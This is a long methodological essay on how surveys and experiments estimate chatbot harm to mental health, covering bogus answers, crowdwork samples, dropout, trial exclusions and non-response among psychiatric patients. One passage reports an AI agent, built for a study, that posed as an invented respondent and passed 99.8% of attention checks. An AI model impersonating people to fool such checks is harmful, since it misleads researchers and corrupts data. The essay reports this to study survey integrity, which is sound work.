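Careless answers distort estimates of rare harms even more than estimates of depression. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 0.2% of its users and a survey reaches 10,000 of them without selection bias. Twenty of the respondents have been harmed, and all of them report it. If 1% of the other 9,980 tick "yes" through carelessness, confusion or mischief, they add about 100 false cases. The estimated prevalence is then 1.2%, six times the true rate, and five in six reported cases are false.

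False "no" answers distort the estimate much less than false "yes" answers, because there are 499 unharmed users for each harmed one. If 1% of the harmed users wrongly answered "no", the survey would miss one case in every five surveys of this size. To keep false cases below a tenth of all reported cases, no more than about one unharmed person in 4,500 could wrongly answer "yes".

False answers can also hide the effect of missing people. In the earlier example, vulnerable users avoided the survey, so it estimated a prevalence of 0.24% when the true figure was 0.39%. If another 1% of respondents falsely answered "yes", the survey would report 1.24%. The researchers might then reasonably worry that they had exaggerated the harm, and not suspect that they had reached too few vulnerable users.

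Studies by Pew Research Center suggest that 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew classed 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources as bogus, compared with about 1% of those from panels that recruit by home address. Bogus respondents tended to answer positively whatever the question. In a later opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some crowdworkers also misreport their use of chatbots. Of the 1,043 people who told Grosse and Ebert at screening that they used a chatbot every week, 43 said in the main survey that they did not use one.

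Respondents who say "yes" to every question bias estimates most when the group being studied is small. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents have a psychotic disorder and a chatbot has harmed 4 of them. Another 100, who have no such disorder, say "yes" to every question. The researchers would count 200 people with psychosis, 104 of them harmed, and report a harm rate of 52% instead of 4%.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about something impossible, like the submarine licence, and dropping everyone who says yes. They can also contact everyone who reports harm and ask which chatbot was involved, what happened and when. In the survey of 10,000, that would mean only about 120 interviews. Neither precaution matters much for common experiences. If 30% of people have used a chatbot for support, a 1% rate of false "yes" answers raises the estimate to only 30.7%.

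### Answers written by AI

Some participants now let a chatbot answer for them. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as an invented person and passed 99.8% of attention checks. Passing such checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent is human, though the experiment did not measure how many respondents are machines.

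Sehgal and colleagues looked for AI help directly by matching the 408 donated ChatGPT histories with the same people's Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They counted a submission as AI-assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer while the person was working on the study. Only 1.0% of submissions were AI-assisted, with no detectable rise over the period. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

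Prolific and the researchers using it did little to discourage participants from using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, nearly the same rate as for unassisted ones. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm both that the instructions had banned AI and that a payment decision had been made. About half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, such as ratings and choices, which Prolific's AI detector does not examine.

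The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. It could be higher because three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose logs Sehgal and colleagues did not have, and because people who rely on AI to complete studies may be less willing to share their histories. It could be lower because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, and such people probably rely on it more than other members do. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that estimated fully automated respondents at no more than 1% on most platforms, though it might have missed an agent as good as Westwood's.

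A 1% rate is too low to distort most experiments, but it is five times the rate of harm in the example above. How much it would bias a harm estimate depends on what the chatbots answer. A chatbot posing as a healthy person would answer "no" and change the estimate very little, while one asked to sound like an interesting participant might make up a bad experience. The bias could also vary between groups, because the odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. Researchers who study harm most want to hear from heavy users, whose answers are the most likely to come from a chatbot.

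### Surveys of chatbot use for mental health

Survey estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support range from under 3% to 35%. The surveys differ in more than how they recruited participants, so recruitment may not explain the whole range.

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, invited 2,125 people aged 12 to 21 from two probability panels, and half responded. Of the respondents, 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar, nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in the same age range, in which the figure had risen to 19.2%, according to The Washington Times (2026).

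Allem and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 and found that 34.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support (Wong, 2026, *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*). Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 AI users in Israel and found that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or help with coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was almost half (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). The lowest figure, 2.7%, comes from a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

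| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | Americans aged 12–21 | Ever, when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| RAND, November 2025 | Americans aged 12–21 | When sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Allem and colleagues, 2026 | Americans aged 18–24 | Ever, for mental health support | 34.1% |
| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | Americans aged 18–49 on Connect | At least one day in a typical week | 35% |
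| Hadar Shoval and colleagues, 2026 | AI users in Israel | At least once, for support or coping | 29.3% |
| English students, 2026 | Secondary school students | For mental health support | 2.7% |

The Israeli figure is a share of AI users only. If half of all adults were users, it would come to about 15% of adults.

Question wording may matter as much. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 80 of the 908 respondents aged 12 to 17 (about 9% before weighting) had asked AI for help with a bad mood, over three times the English figure. Teenagers who have asked ChatGPT what to do after a fight with a friend might say yes to a question about feeling angry but no to one about mental health support. The two surveys also come from different countries, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

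Age and date could account for most of the difference between McBain and colleagues' 13.1% and Allem and colleagues' 34.1%. In the earlier survey, the rate among people aged 18 to 21 was 22.2%. Across all ages, the rate rose by nearly half between early 2025 and November 2025, although the second questionnaire added "stressed" to the list of feelings and named more chatbots. If use among 18- to 21-year-olds grew at the same pace, it would have reached about 33%, close to Allem and colleagues' result. This estimate is rough, because the 22.2% comes from only 147 people and could easily be several points off, but it leaves no obvious difference for recruitment to explain.

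Ueda and colleagues' survey is harder to reconcile with the probability panels. Its 35% figure counts only people who used AI for mental health concerns every week. In McBain and colleagues' survey, about a third of those who sought advice did so weekly, which implies a weekly rate of 7% to 8% among 18- to 21-year-olds. Allowing for growth up to October 2025 raises this to about 11%, a third of the 35% found on Connect.

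Recruitment is a plausible cause, since Connect's members spend a lot of time online and the invitation mentioned seeking help. Ueda and colleagues also defined mental health concerns broadly enough to include personal difficulties. They asked on how many days people used AI for these concerns, which may draw more positive answers than a yes-or-no question. Separating these causes would require asking both kinds of panel identical questions in the same month. Ueda and colleagues say that their percentages should not be read as national estimates.

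The survey results are more consistent on who uses chatbots this way. Distressed people did so more often in both the Connect and Israeli samples. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that in RAND's nationally representative survey, the odds of such use were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Because the pattern appears in samples recruited in different ways, it is less likely to result from self-selection, though all of these surveys could still miss the same people.

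Researchers had a similar argument early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteer surveys of mental health multiplied. In *Says who?*, a comment in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Pierce, McManus and colleagues (2020) warned that even very large convenience samples could not give reliable estimates of prevalence. They favoured returning to probability samples set up before the pandemic. In a separate paper that year, Pierce and other colleagues did this with a long-running British household study and found that the share of adults with clinically significant distress had risen from 18.9% in 2018–19 to 27.3% in April 2020. A new volunteer survey that month could have estimated distress, but without an earlier measurement from a comparable sample, researchers could not have told how much of it was new. Any chatbot survey that starts now has the same limitation.

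### What crowdwork does well

Some studies are possible only because crowdwork is fast and cheap. Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 people in a day, and Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 in four days. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. A probability panel with a few thousand members could not supply that many people.

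Many crowdworkers also pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could collect their fixed fee after two turns with the chatbot, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Only 15 of Ueda and colleagues' 1,805 respondents finished in under a minute or gave the same answer to every attitude question. When 108 attentive MTurk workers took both of Ophir and colleagues' depression surveys four months apart, their scores correlated at 0.79, which would be very unlikely if they had clicked at random.

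Data quality varies widely between studies. Ophir and colleagues had to set aside 38% of their second sample, and in one mental health study only 2.6% of MTurk participants were usable. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, call the 2.6% figure unusually low and attribute it partly to misunderstandings about how to use the platform. This is a fair defence of crowdwork against the charge that its data are worthless, but better attention checks cannot make up for the absence of people who never joined.

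Demographic quotas have a similar limit. They easily prevent a sample from being too young or too male, and Ueda and colleagues used them for sex, age, race and ethnicity. But if demographic differences explain only about 4% of the excess depression on MTurk, quotas or weights based on those characteristics would leave nearly all of it.

The higher rate of depression among crowdworkers is useful for some studies. Recruiting two groups of 100 depressed users for an experiment would require screening about 1,800 crowdworkers if 11% had major depression, compared with about 5,600 people from the general population at 3.6%. At the £0.15 per person that Grosse and Ebert paid, screening 1,800 people would cost £270 before platform fees.

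Crowdwork is much less suited to studying rare and sudden illness. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and Prolific's members have them at the same rate, about 16 of its 53,504 active British members will have one in a given year. Even if all 16 used chatbots and took every study they saw, a one-day survey would miss most of the episodes.

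## Whom chatbot experiments screen out or lose

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots affect people by having American ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants. The study randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

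Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group, a small effect. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the 14-day group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the control group. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also saw more people face to face, but the two groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or general well-being. This suggests that everyday ChatGPT use makes people slightly lonelier, at least among the kind of people who took part.

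### Who could enter the deactivation experiment

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, invited the 1,250 who qualified and randomized 625. Of these, 500 completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, about 6% of the people screened.

Participants had to have used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day for at least the past month, and Chrome had to be their main browser. These rules exclude light users, new users, and people whose main chatbot is a companion app such as Replika. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection accounted for only 3.2% of the conversations collected.

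People also had to be willing to accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Without this rule, many people assigned to stop would have refused or cheated, and the two groups would no longer have been comparable. But the rule also means that the users who depend most on the chatbot are the most likely to be missing from the study. Someone who uses ChatGPT to tidy up emails may happily take the $40, while someone who talks to it every night because they have no one else to talk to might turn down several times as much.

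Suppose 10% of otherwise eligible users are highly dependent, and that 20% of them would accept the $40, compared with 50% of everyone else. Dependent users would make up only about 4% of the people who qualify. If stopping lowered dependent users' loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations and everyone else's by 0.05, the average reduction would be 0.095 among all eligible users but 0.069 in the experiment. If stopping instead took away dependent users' main source of comfort and raised their loneliness by 0.5, the experiment would show a small average reduction (0.027) when the true average was close to zero. So the rule could make chatbots look either less or more harmful than they are.

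The offer may also have attracted people who already wanted to cut down, and $40 matters more to someone short of money.

The paper doesn't make clear how many people turned the offer down. After listing the other four requirements, Zhao and colleagues write that "these participants (N=2,895)" were also willing to accept the payment, and then that 1,250 of those screened met the criteria. If 2,895 of all 7,900 were willing, 63% were unwilling. If 2,895 met the other four requirements and 1,250 of them accepted, 57% refused. On the most literal reading, all 2,895 met every requirement, which conflicts with the figure of 1,250. None of these readings gives a reliable refusal rate or shows whether dependent users refused more often than others.

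Half of those who qualified were never randomized either. Zhao and colleagues excluded only five people for failing attention checks. Others may have arrived after the planned sample of 625 was full, or been unwilling to install software that monitors their ChatGPT account.

### Why more of the control group left

In the 14-day group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey (263 of 306), compared with 74.3% of the control group (237 of 319). The control group lost more people, although in most experiments one would expect more to leave the group with the harder task.

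Money is the most likely reason. All participants could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys, but the 14-day group could earn another $80 for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the control group's one day. Zhao and colleagues had asked the control group to abstain for that day partly to keep dropout even between groups. This may have helped, but control participants who had finished the day had little more to gain by staying in the study.

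This unequal dropout could have biased the result in either direction. Control participants whose social lives were improving might have dropped out because they were too busy for more surveys. The remaining controls would then be lonelier than the full control group, and abstinence would look more helpful than it was. If controls left because they were becoming lonelier or more depressed, abstinence would look less helpful than it was.

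Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways. In their main analysis, they used every survey each person completed, including those from people who later left, and assumed that the missing answers were missing at random. In a second analysis, they gave extra weight to people who resembled those who had left, and the estimate was similar in size and direction. Both methods rely on what the researchers had recorded, so neither can correct for people who left because their loneliness changed after their last survey.

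By a rough calculation, the lost controls alone could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen about 0.39 standard deviations more than that of the controls who stayed (0.10 / 0.257). That is nearly four times the effect and seems unlikely. But a gap of only about 0.04 would make the result statistically non-significant. The finding that loneliness fell is therefore fairly robust to dropout, but its statistical significance is fragile. The larger effect at follow-up is less certain because it is based on 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the controls.

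Of the 263 people in the 14-day group who finished, 49 used AI at some point during the two weeks they were meant to go without it. They may well include the most dependent users in the sample, so the experiment provides the least evidence about stopping among the people who find it hardest.

### Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

Three other experiments had people use a chatbot for several weeks. Their samples and dropout rates differ widely.

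Fang, Liu and colleagues recruited American adults through CloudResearch for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study they ran with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with one of two voices. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited British adults on Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers adjusted an open model to make it warmer and more like a friend, or colder and more like a tool, and had people talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned Prolific members to chat with Replika or play word games.

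| Experiment | Task | Entered | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | 625 | 500 (80%) |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 2,539 | 981 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | 2,028 | 1,820 (90%) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | 183 | 155 (85%) |

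Fang and colleagues' final sample leaves out 1,558 of the people who enrolled. Some quit, and others failed to meet strict participation rules. Participants had to complete each weekly survey within 72 hours, could not miss the daily task three days in a row in any week, and had to send an average of at least ten messages per session. These rules ensured that the remaining participants used the chatbot, but they would also have excluded someone who spent three days in hospital or was too depressed to open a survey that week.

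Fang and colleagues removed people who did not keep to their assigned mode, which may also have distorted the comparison between text and voice. People in the voice groups could still type, but the text group had no voice function, so the rule could hardly have removed anyone from it. The voice groups may therefore have lost members who preferred to type about private matters, while the text group kept similar people. At the end, the text group was slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the voice groups, after adjusting for time spent chatting. The rule could explain part of that difference, though nobody can tell how much without knowing how many people it removed.

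The people who remained were mostly light users with few problems. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After a week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none, and nobody in the sample resembled the 24-year-old who talks to a chatbot for most of the night.

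Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the experiment had no group without AI, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the decline. They also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, but they did not randomly assign chat time, so lonelier people may have chatted more.

Kirk and colleagues lost far fewer people. They let participants miss one session a week, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Before randomizing participants, they excluded people who failed attention checks, so these exclusions could not unbalance the groups. Their design shows that a month-long chatbot experiment can avoid heavy losses, although paying participants £12 an hour plus bonuses probably helped too.

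Even so, the experiment could have missed severe harm to a small minority. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold chatbots, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If the warm chatbot had lowered the emotional health of 4% of participants by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have fallen by 0.04, which is still within the interval. The experiment was better at finding mild, common effects. Having emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, rather than political conversations with a cold one, led about one additional person in 11 to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

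Participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, but they used it only to report technical faults. When something happens to none of n people, the upper end of a 95% interval for its true rate is about 3/n. For the 1,996 people who started the conversations, that is 0.15%, or 1,500 people per million. Worsening psychosis is much rarer than that. Even at the rate Bergson and colleagues found among Vanderbilt's psychiatric patients (0.013%), a group this size would have only about a quarter of a case on average. Kirk and colleagues caution that they studied a general population and that reports of crises suggest vulnerable users can come to harm.

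Guingrich and Graziano interviewed participants over Zoom on the first and last days, recording the audio, and required screenshots to prove daily use. Participants who did the task on fewer than four days in a week risked removal. The interviews could easily put off people who are paranoid or very anxious around strangers, and the same traits might draw them to a chatbot. Dropout was low and fairly even, with 12 people leaving the Replika group and 16 leaving the word-game group. As planned, Guingrich and Graziano analysed only those who finished. They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but a harm that befell one user in fifty would probably have affected at most two of the 78 people left in the Replika group.

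### How therapy chatbot trials choose their patients

Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people with mental health problems, but they usually exclude those at greatest risk.

The best-known example is Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva).

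According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, The Mental Elf's independent review of the trial, 106 people received Therabot, 104 went on a waiting list, and only 7 of the 210 were lost over eight weeks. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. So few losses can't explain a difference of that size. But the result applies to people who passed the screening. About 60% of them had a university degree, and according to the review, they may have been younger and more open to AI than most patients.

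Screening did not remove all the risk. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. They could do this because they read every reply after Therabot sent it. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with staff supervision, which people who use ChatGPT at home for the same purpose don't have.

Other trials have similar rules. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot in 160 people. It excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* bars anyone who has ever been diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder or hospitalized for suicidality. According to the trial listing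 site Syfrah, people already in therapy will also use a chatbot "like chatgpt" in that trial.

A lifetime rule like this excludes people who have been well for ten years. It also lets in some people who are about to have a first psychotic episode, the group that made up most of the Vanderbilt cases.

Reviews can exclude still more people. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025), which pools trials for depression and anxiety, leaves out people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders, a category in which it includes bipolar disorder. Any trial of such patients would therefore be missing from the review. Its average result can describe how well chatbots work for moderately unwell people, but it is not evidence that they are safe for everyone with a mental illness.

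### Users who have quit or died

The deactivation experiment, like other studies of current users, excluded people who had already quit. The resulting error is called survivorship bias.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and it harms 50 of them in the first few months. By the time researchers run a survey, 60% of the harmed users have quit, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers find 20 harmed people among the 780 remaining users, a rate of 2.6%, although the chatbot harmed 5% of the people who started using it.

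The bias reverses if the harm is being unable to stop. If only 10% of the harmed users quit, 45 of them remain among the 805 users surveyed, or 5.6%. A study of current users may therefore undercount people frightened by a chatbot and slightly overcount people who depend on it.

Survivorship could also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. But people with busy social lives may be more likely to stop using ChatGPT, leaving a growing share of users who rely on it instead of on other people. The effect would then be larger among people with older accounts even if no individual's habits had changed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people from their first month and keep contacting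 those who quit.

Participants who die are harder to count. In an online experiment, researchers see only that the participant has stopped returning surveys. They will record a dropout unless they have asked for a contact person or can check official records.

### Including people at risk

Researchers exclude people at risk for good reasons. A team that recruits online may not know where a participant is, so it could not send help quickly. Someone in acute psychosis may be unable to give informed consent. Assigning a suicidal person to talk to a chatbot that might respond badly would knowingly expose them to danger. Taking a chatbot away could also endanger a lonely person who has nothing else to talk to at night.

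Studies have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea into people's heads, which is another worry among some researchers and ethics boards. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, randomly gave 2,342 American high school students a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others, and the same was true among students with depression or a past suicide attempt. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

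This evidence removes one reason for leaving suicidal people, or questions about suicide, out of surveys. It does not show that assigning a suicidal person to use a chatbot is safe, because a month of conversation is very different from answering a few questions. The case for excluding suicidal people is therefore strong when a study would increase their exposure to a chatbot, and much weaker when it would only observe what they already do.

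Excluding people with bipolar disorder from trials also has a drawback. They can still open ChatGPT whenever they like, so exclusion doesn't protect them from it, and nobody measures what happens when they use it.

The experiments described above already used many of the safeguards that a more inclusive study would need. Heinz and colleagues had staff read the conversations and contact participants. Kirk and colleagues let people end a session and alert the team with one click, and they held weekly debriefs. Fang and colleagues listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, in *Examining the Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, tracked suicidality during a trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. A trial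 that admits people at risk would also need an emergency contact for each participant, a clinician on call, and an independent board with the power to stop it.

Researchers can reduce the risk further by testing a safeguard. They could recruit people with bipolar disorder who already talk to a chatbot at night, and randomly give half of them a version that ends conversations after midnight. The other half would carry on as before, so nobody would use a chatbot more because of the study. If the safeguard helped, the trial would estimate by how much and provide good evidence that late-night use had been doing harm. Researchers could start with people whose illness is stable and extend the trial to those at higher risk if the first group came to no harm.

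### Tests with invented users

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating users. They write a profile, such as a man who hasn't slept for three days and believes he has discovered a secret code, and a person or another AI model plays him in a conversation with the chatbot. Clinicians or software then rate the chatbot's replies. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) accepts both studies that enrolled people at risk of suicide and studies that simulated them.

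Such tests let researchers put the same profile to ten chatbots, or to the same chatbot before and after an update, and a dangerous reply hurts no one. Researchers can also test situations that would almost never come up in an experiment with 2,000 volunteers.

But the result is a rate of bad replies, which is only one part of a harm estimate. In a simple model:

prevalence of harm = share of users in the situation × chance of a bad reply × chance that a bad reply causes harm

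Suppose a chatbot encourages the invented man's delusion in 10% of conversations. If 0.1% of real users are in a similar state and a bad reply harms one in five who get one, the chatbot harms 20 users per million. If 1% are in such a state and a bad reply harms half of those who get one, it harms 500 per million. The test result is the same in both cases, so estimating the harm also requires data from real people on how many are in this state and how often a bad reply harms them.

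The rate of bad replies may be inaccurate, because it depends on how closely the scripted users resemble real ones. Researchers tend to base them on known cases, so they are likely to miss kinds of crisis that nobody has reported yet. Scripted users may also describe their symptoms more clearly than real users would, and they usually leave after a few exchanges, whereas someone becoming delusional might return to the same conversation every night for weeks.

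## Whether people in mental distress answer surveys less often

A survey's own data contain almost nothing about the people who refused it. Researchers in the Nordic countries can learn about them from official records of hospital care, prescriptions and benefits, because every resident has a personal identification number that appears in those records. They draw a sample from the population register, invite everyone in it to take the survey, and match all of them to the records. With this method, called register linkage, researchers can count how many refusers had received treatment for depression or psychosis.

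Register linkage gives the strongest evidence on who doesn't answer surveys, because the main alternative is to go back to refusers with a few short questions, and most of them refuse again. But linkage detects only illness that led to treatment or a benefit. *Utilization of psychiatric care and antidepressants among people with different severity* (Sun, Möller and colleagues, 2018) followed 257 people in Stockholm whose questionnaire answers indicated severe depression. Only 36.6% of them had specialist outpatient care for a mental disorder between 2001 and 2014, so a linkage study that relied on specialist care would probably have counted most of them as healthy.

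### Lower participation among people with a diagnosis

*Impact of non-participation bias due to psychiatric illness on mortality* (Rygner, Ellervik and colleagues, 2024) examined a general health study in the Danish municipality of Næstved. Between 2010 and 2013, the study invited 49,707 adults to fill in a questionnaire and come to a hospital for an examination and blood and urine tests, and 42.7% took part. Among the 3,276 people with a diagnosis from a psychiatric hospital or clinic, 25.1% took part, compared with 43.9% of everyone else. As a result, only 3.9% of participants had a diagnosis, compared with 6.6% of those invited, so a count based on participants alone would have found about three-fifths of the true prevalence.

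People with the most severe illnesses took part least. About 30% of people with depression or anxiety took part, compared with 15% of those with schizophrenia or related disorders and 8% of those with organic disorders, a group that includes dementia. Among people with any diagnosis, 19% of those with three or more psychiatric admissions took part, compared with 27% of those with none. The gap was much smaller for milder illness. Among people who had ever collected an antidepressant prescription, 36% took part, compared with 45% of those who never had.

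Before adjustment, the odds of not taking part were 2.33 times as high for people with a diagnosis as for others. Adjusting for age, sex, education, marital status, residence and country of origin reduced the odds ratio to 1.84, so demographic differences explain some of the gap.

The patients who took part also poorly represented those who didn't. Rygner and colleagues followed deaths for five years, this time counting anyone with a diagnosis or at least three prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, which was 31% of the people invited. Participants died at a rate of 9.3 per 1,000 a year, and non-participants at 42.0. Some of the non-participants were older, but after adjustment for age and the other characteristics, the death rate among non-participants was still about 2.7 times that of participants.

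Correcting the share of psychiatric patients in the sample would have helped very little. Weighting participants with a psychiatric history so that they made up 31% of the sample would raise the estimated death rate for the whole population from 6.2 to about 6.4 per 1,000, still far below the true rate of 16.3. Many of the people who died may have been too ill to come to a hospital for tests, whatever their diagnosis. A chatbot survey would have the same problem if patients harmed by chatbots are less able to answer than other patients with the same diagnosis.

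The gap was smaller in a Danish survey that people could complete at home. In *Representativeness of survey participants in relation to mental disorders*, Momen, Lasgaard and colleagues studied a 2017 questionnaire about health and social life that 62% of invited residents of central Denmark answered. They were not allowed to identify individual refusers, so they compared the 32,417 participants with all 1,063,082 people who could have received an invitation. In that population, 10.4% had a psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8.2% of participants did. The share of participants with a diagnosis was therefore about 79% of the share in the population, compared with 59% in Næstved. A plausible reason is that answering a questionnaire at home takes less effort, though the two surveys differed in other ways too.

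After Momen and colleagues applied the survey's standard weights, which use demographic data and visits to doctors but no psychiatric information, the 8.2% rose to 9.5%. Mood and anxiety disorders were then about as common in the sample as in the population. Substance use disorders were still less common in the sample (1.37% against 1.87%), and organic disorders were only about half as common as in the population.

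How long an illness has lasted may also matter. Nilsen, Knapstad and colleagues (2025), in *Non-response bias in the Norwegian Counties Public Health Survey*, linked 34,925 people invited to a 2018 web survey in western Norway to records of three benefits. Overall, 45.3% answered.

| Benefit received for a mental health problem | People invited | Answered | Likelihood of answering, compared with people not on that benefit (adjusted) |
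|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness benefit (up to one year) | 305 | 46.2% | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08) |
| Work assessment allowance (prolonged illness) | 322 | 34.2% | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Disability pension (permanent) | 463 | 36.7% | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.92) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. People on short-term sick leave for a psychological problem answered about as often as other workers, while people with lasting psychological problems answered less often. General ill health does not fully explain this, because the response rate of people with a disability pension for muscle or joint disease did not differ significantly from that of people without a pension. Nilsen and colleagues also mention earlier research on the same surveys that found minimal health differences between early and late respondents. A researcher who used late respondents to estimate the health of people who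 never answered would probably have missed the lower response rate among people with lasting mental illness.

Older studies mostly agree that people with psychiatric disorders are less likely to take part in surveys. In PART, a study of mental health, work and relationships in Stockholm, researchers sent a questionnaire to 19,744 randomly chosen adults between 1998 and 2000, and 53% took part. *Psychosocial correlates with depressive symptoms six years after a first episode* (Forsell, Levander and Cullberg, 2004) reports that people with a psychiatric diagnosis in the hospital or disability registers were less likely to answer, but doesn't give the size of the difference. *Non-participation in a field survey with respect to psychiatric disorders* reports that people with a psychiatric disorder in a Finnish cohort took part less in all three phases, and that neither gender nor education explained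 the difference. Rygner and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study in which people with disability pensions for psychosis, personality disorders or substance abuse were heavily over-represented among those who didn't take part.

These absences do not necessarily distort the links between characteristics. In PART, gender, income and education were associated with having a psychiatric diagnosis to a similar degree among participants and non-participants. Momen and colleagues found much the same for the links between mental disorders and nine groups of physical illness. However, none of these researchers examined a behaviour like late-night chatbot use, which could affect participation more strongly when combined with acute illness.

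### An interview study that attracted people with a psychiatric history

Knudsen, Skogen and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey*, found the opposite pattern. They drew their sample from participants in HUNT4, the fourth round of a large health survey in the Norwegian county of Trøndelag. They invited 16,599 people aged 20 to 65 to an interview about mental and substance use disorders, and offered a gift card worth about $30. Of those invited, 4,220 (25.4%) took part.

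People who had used mental health services were more likely to take part. Of those with any specialist outpatient care, 29.5% took part, compared with 24.5% of those without. Of those who had seen a general practitioner or emergency doctor about a mental health problem, 26.7% took part, compared with 24.2% of those who had not. The odds of not taking part were 22% lower for people with outpatient care, and 32% lower after adjusting for sex, age, marital status, income and education. Less educated people refused more often regardless of their health, which probably hid part of the difference before adjustment.

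The table compares participation in this study with participation in the Danish health examination, by specialist diagnosis.

| Group | Took part in the Danish examination | Took part in the Norwegian interview |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis (Denmark) or no outpatient care (Norway) | 43.9% | 24.5% |
| Mania or bipolar disorder | 33.1% | 38.3% |
| Depression | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 30.0% | 29.9% |
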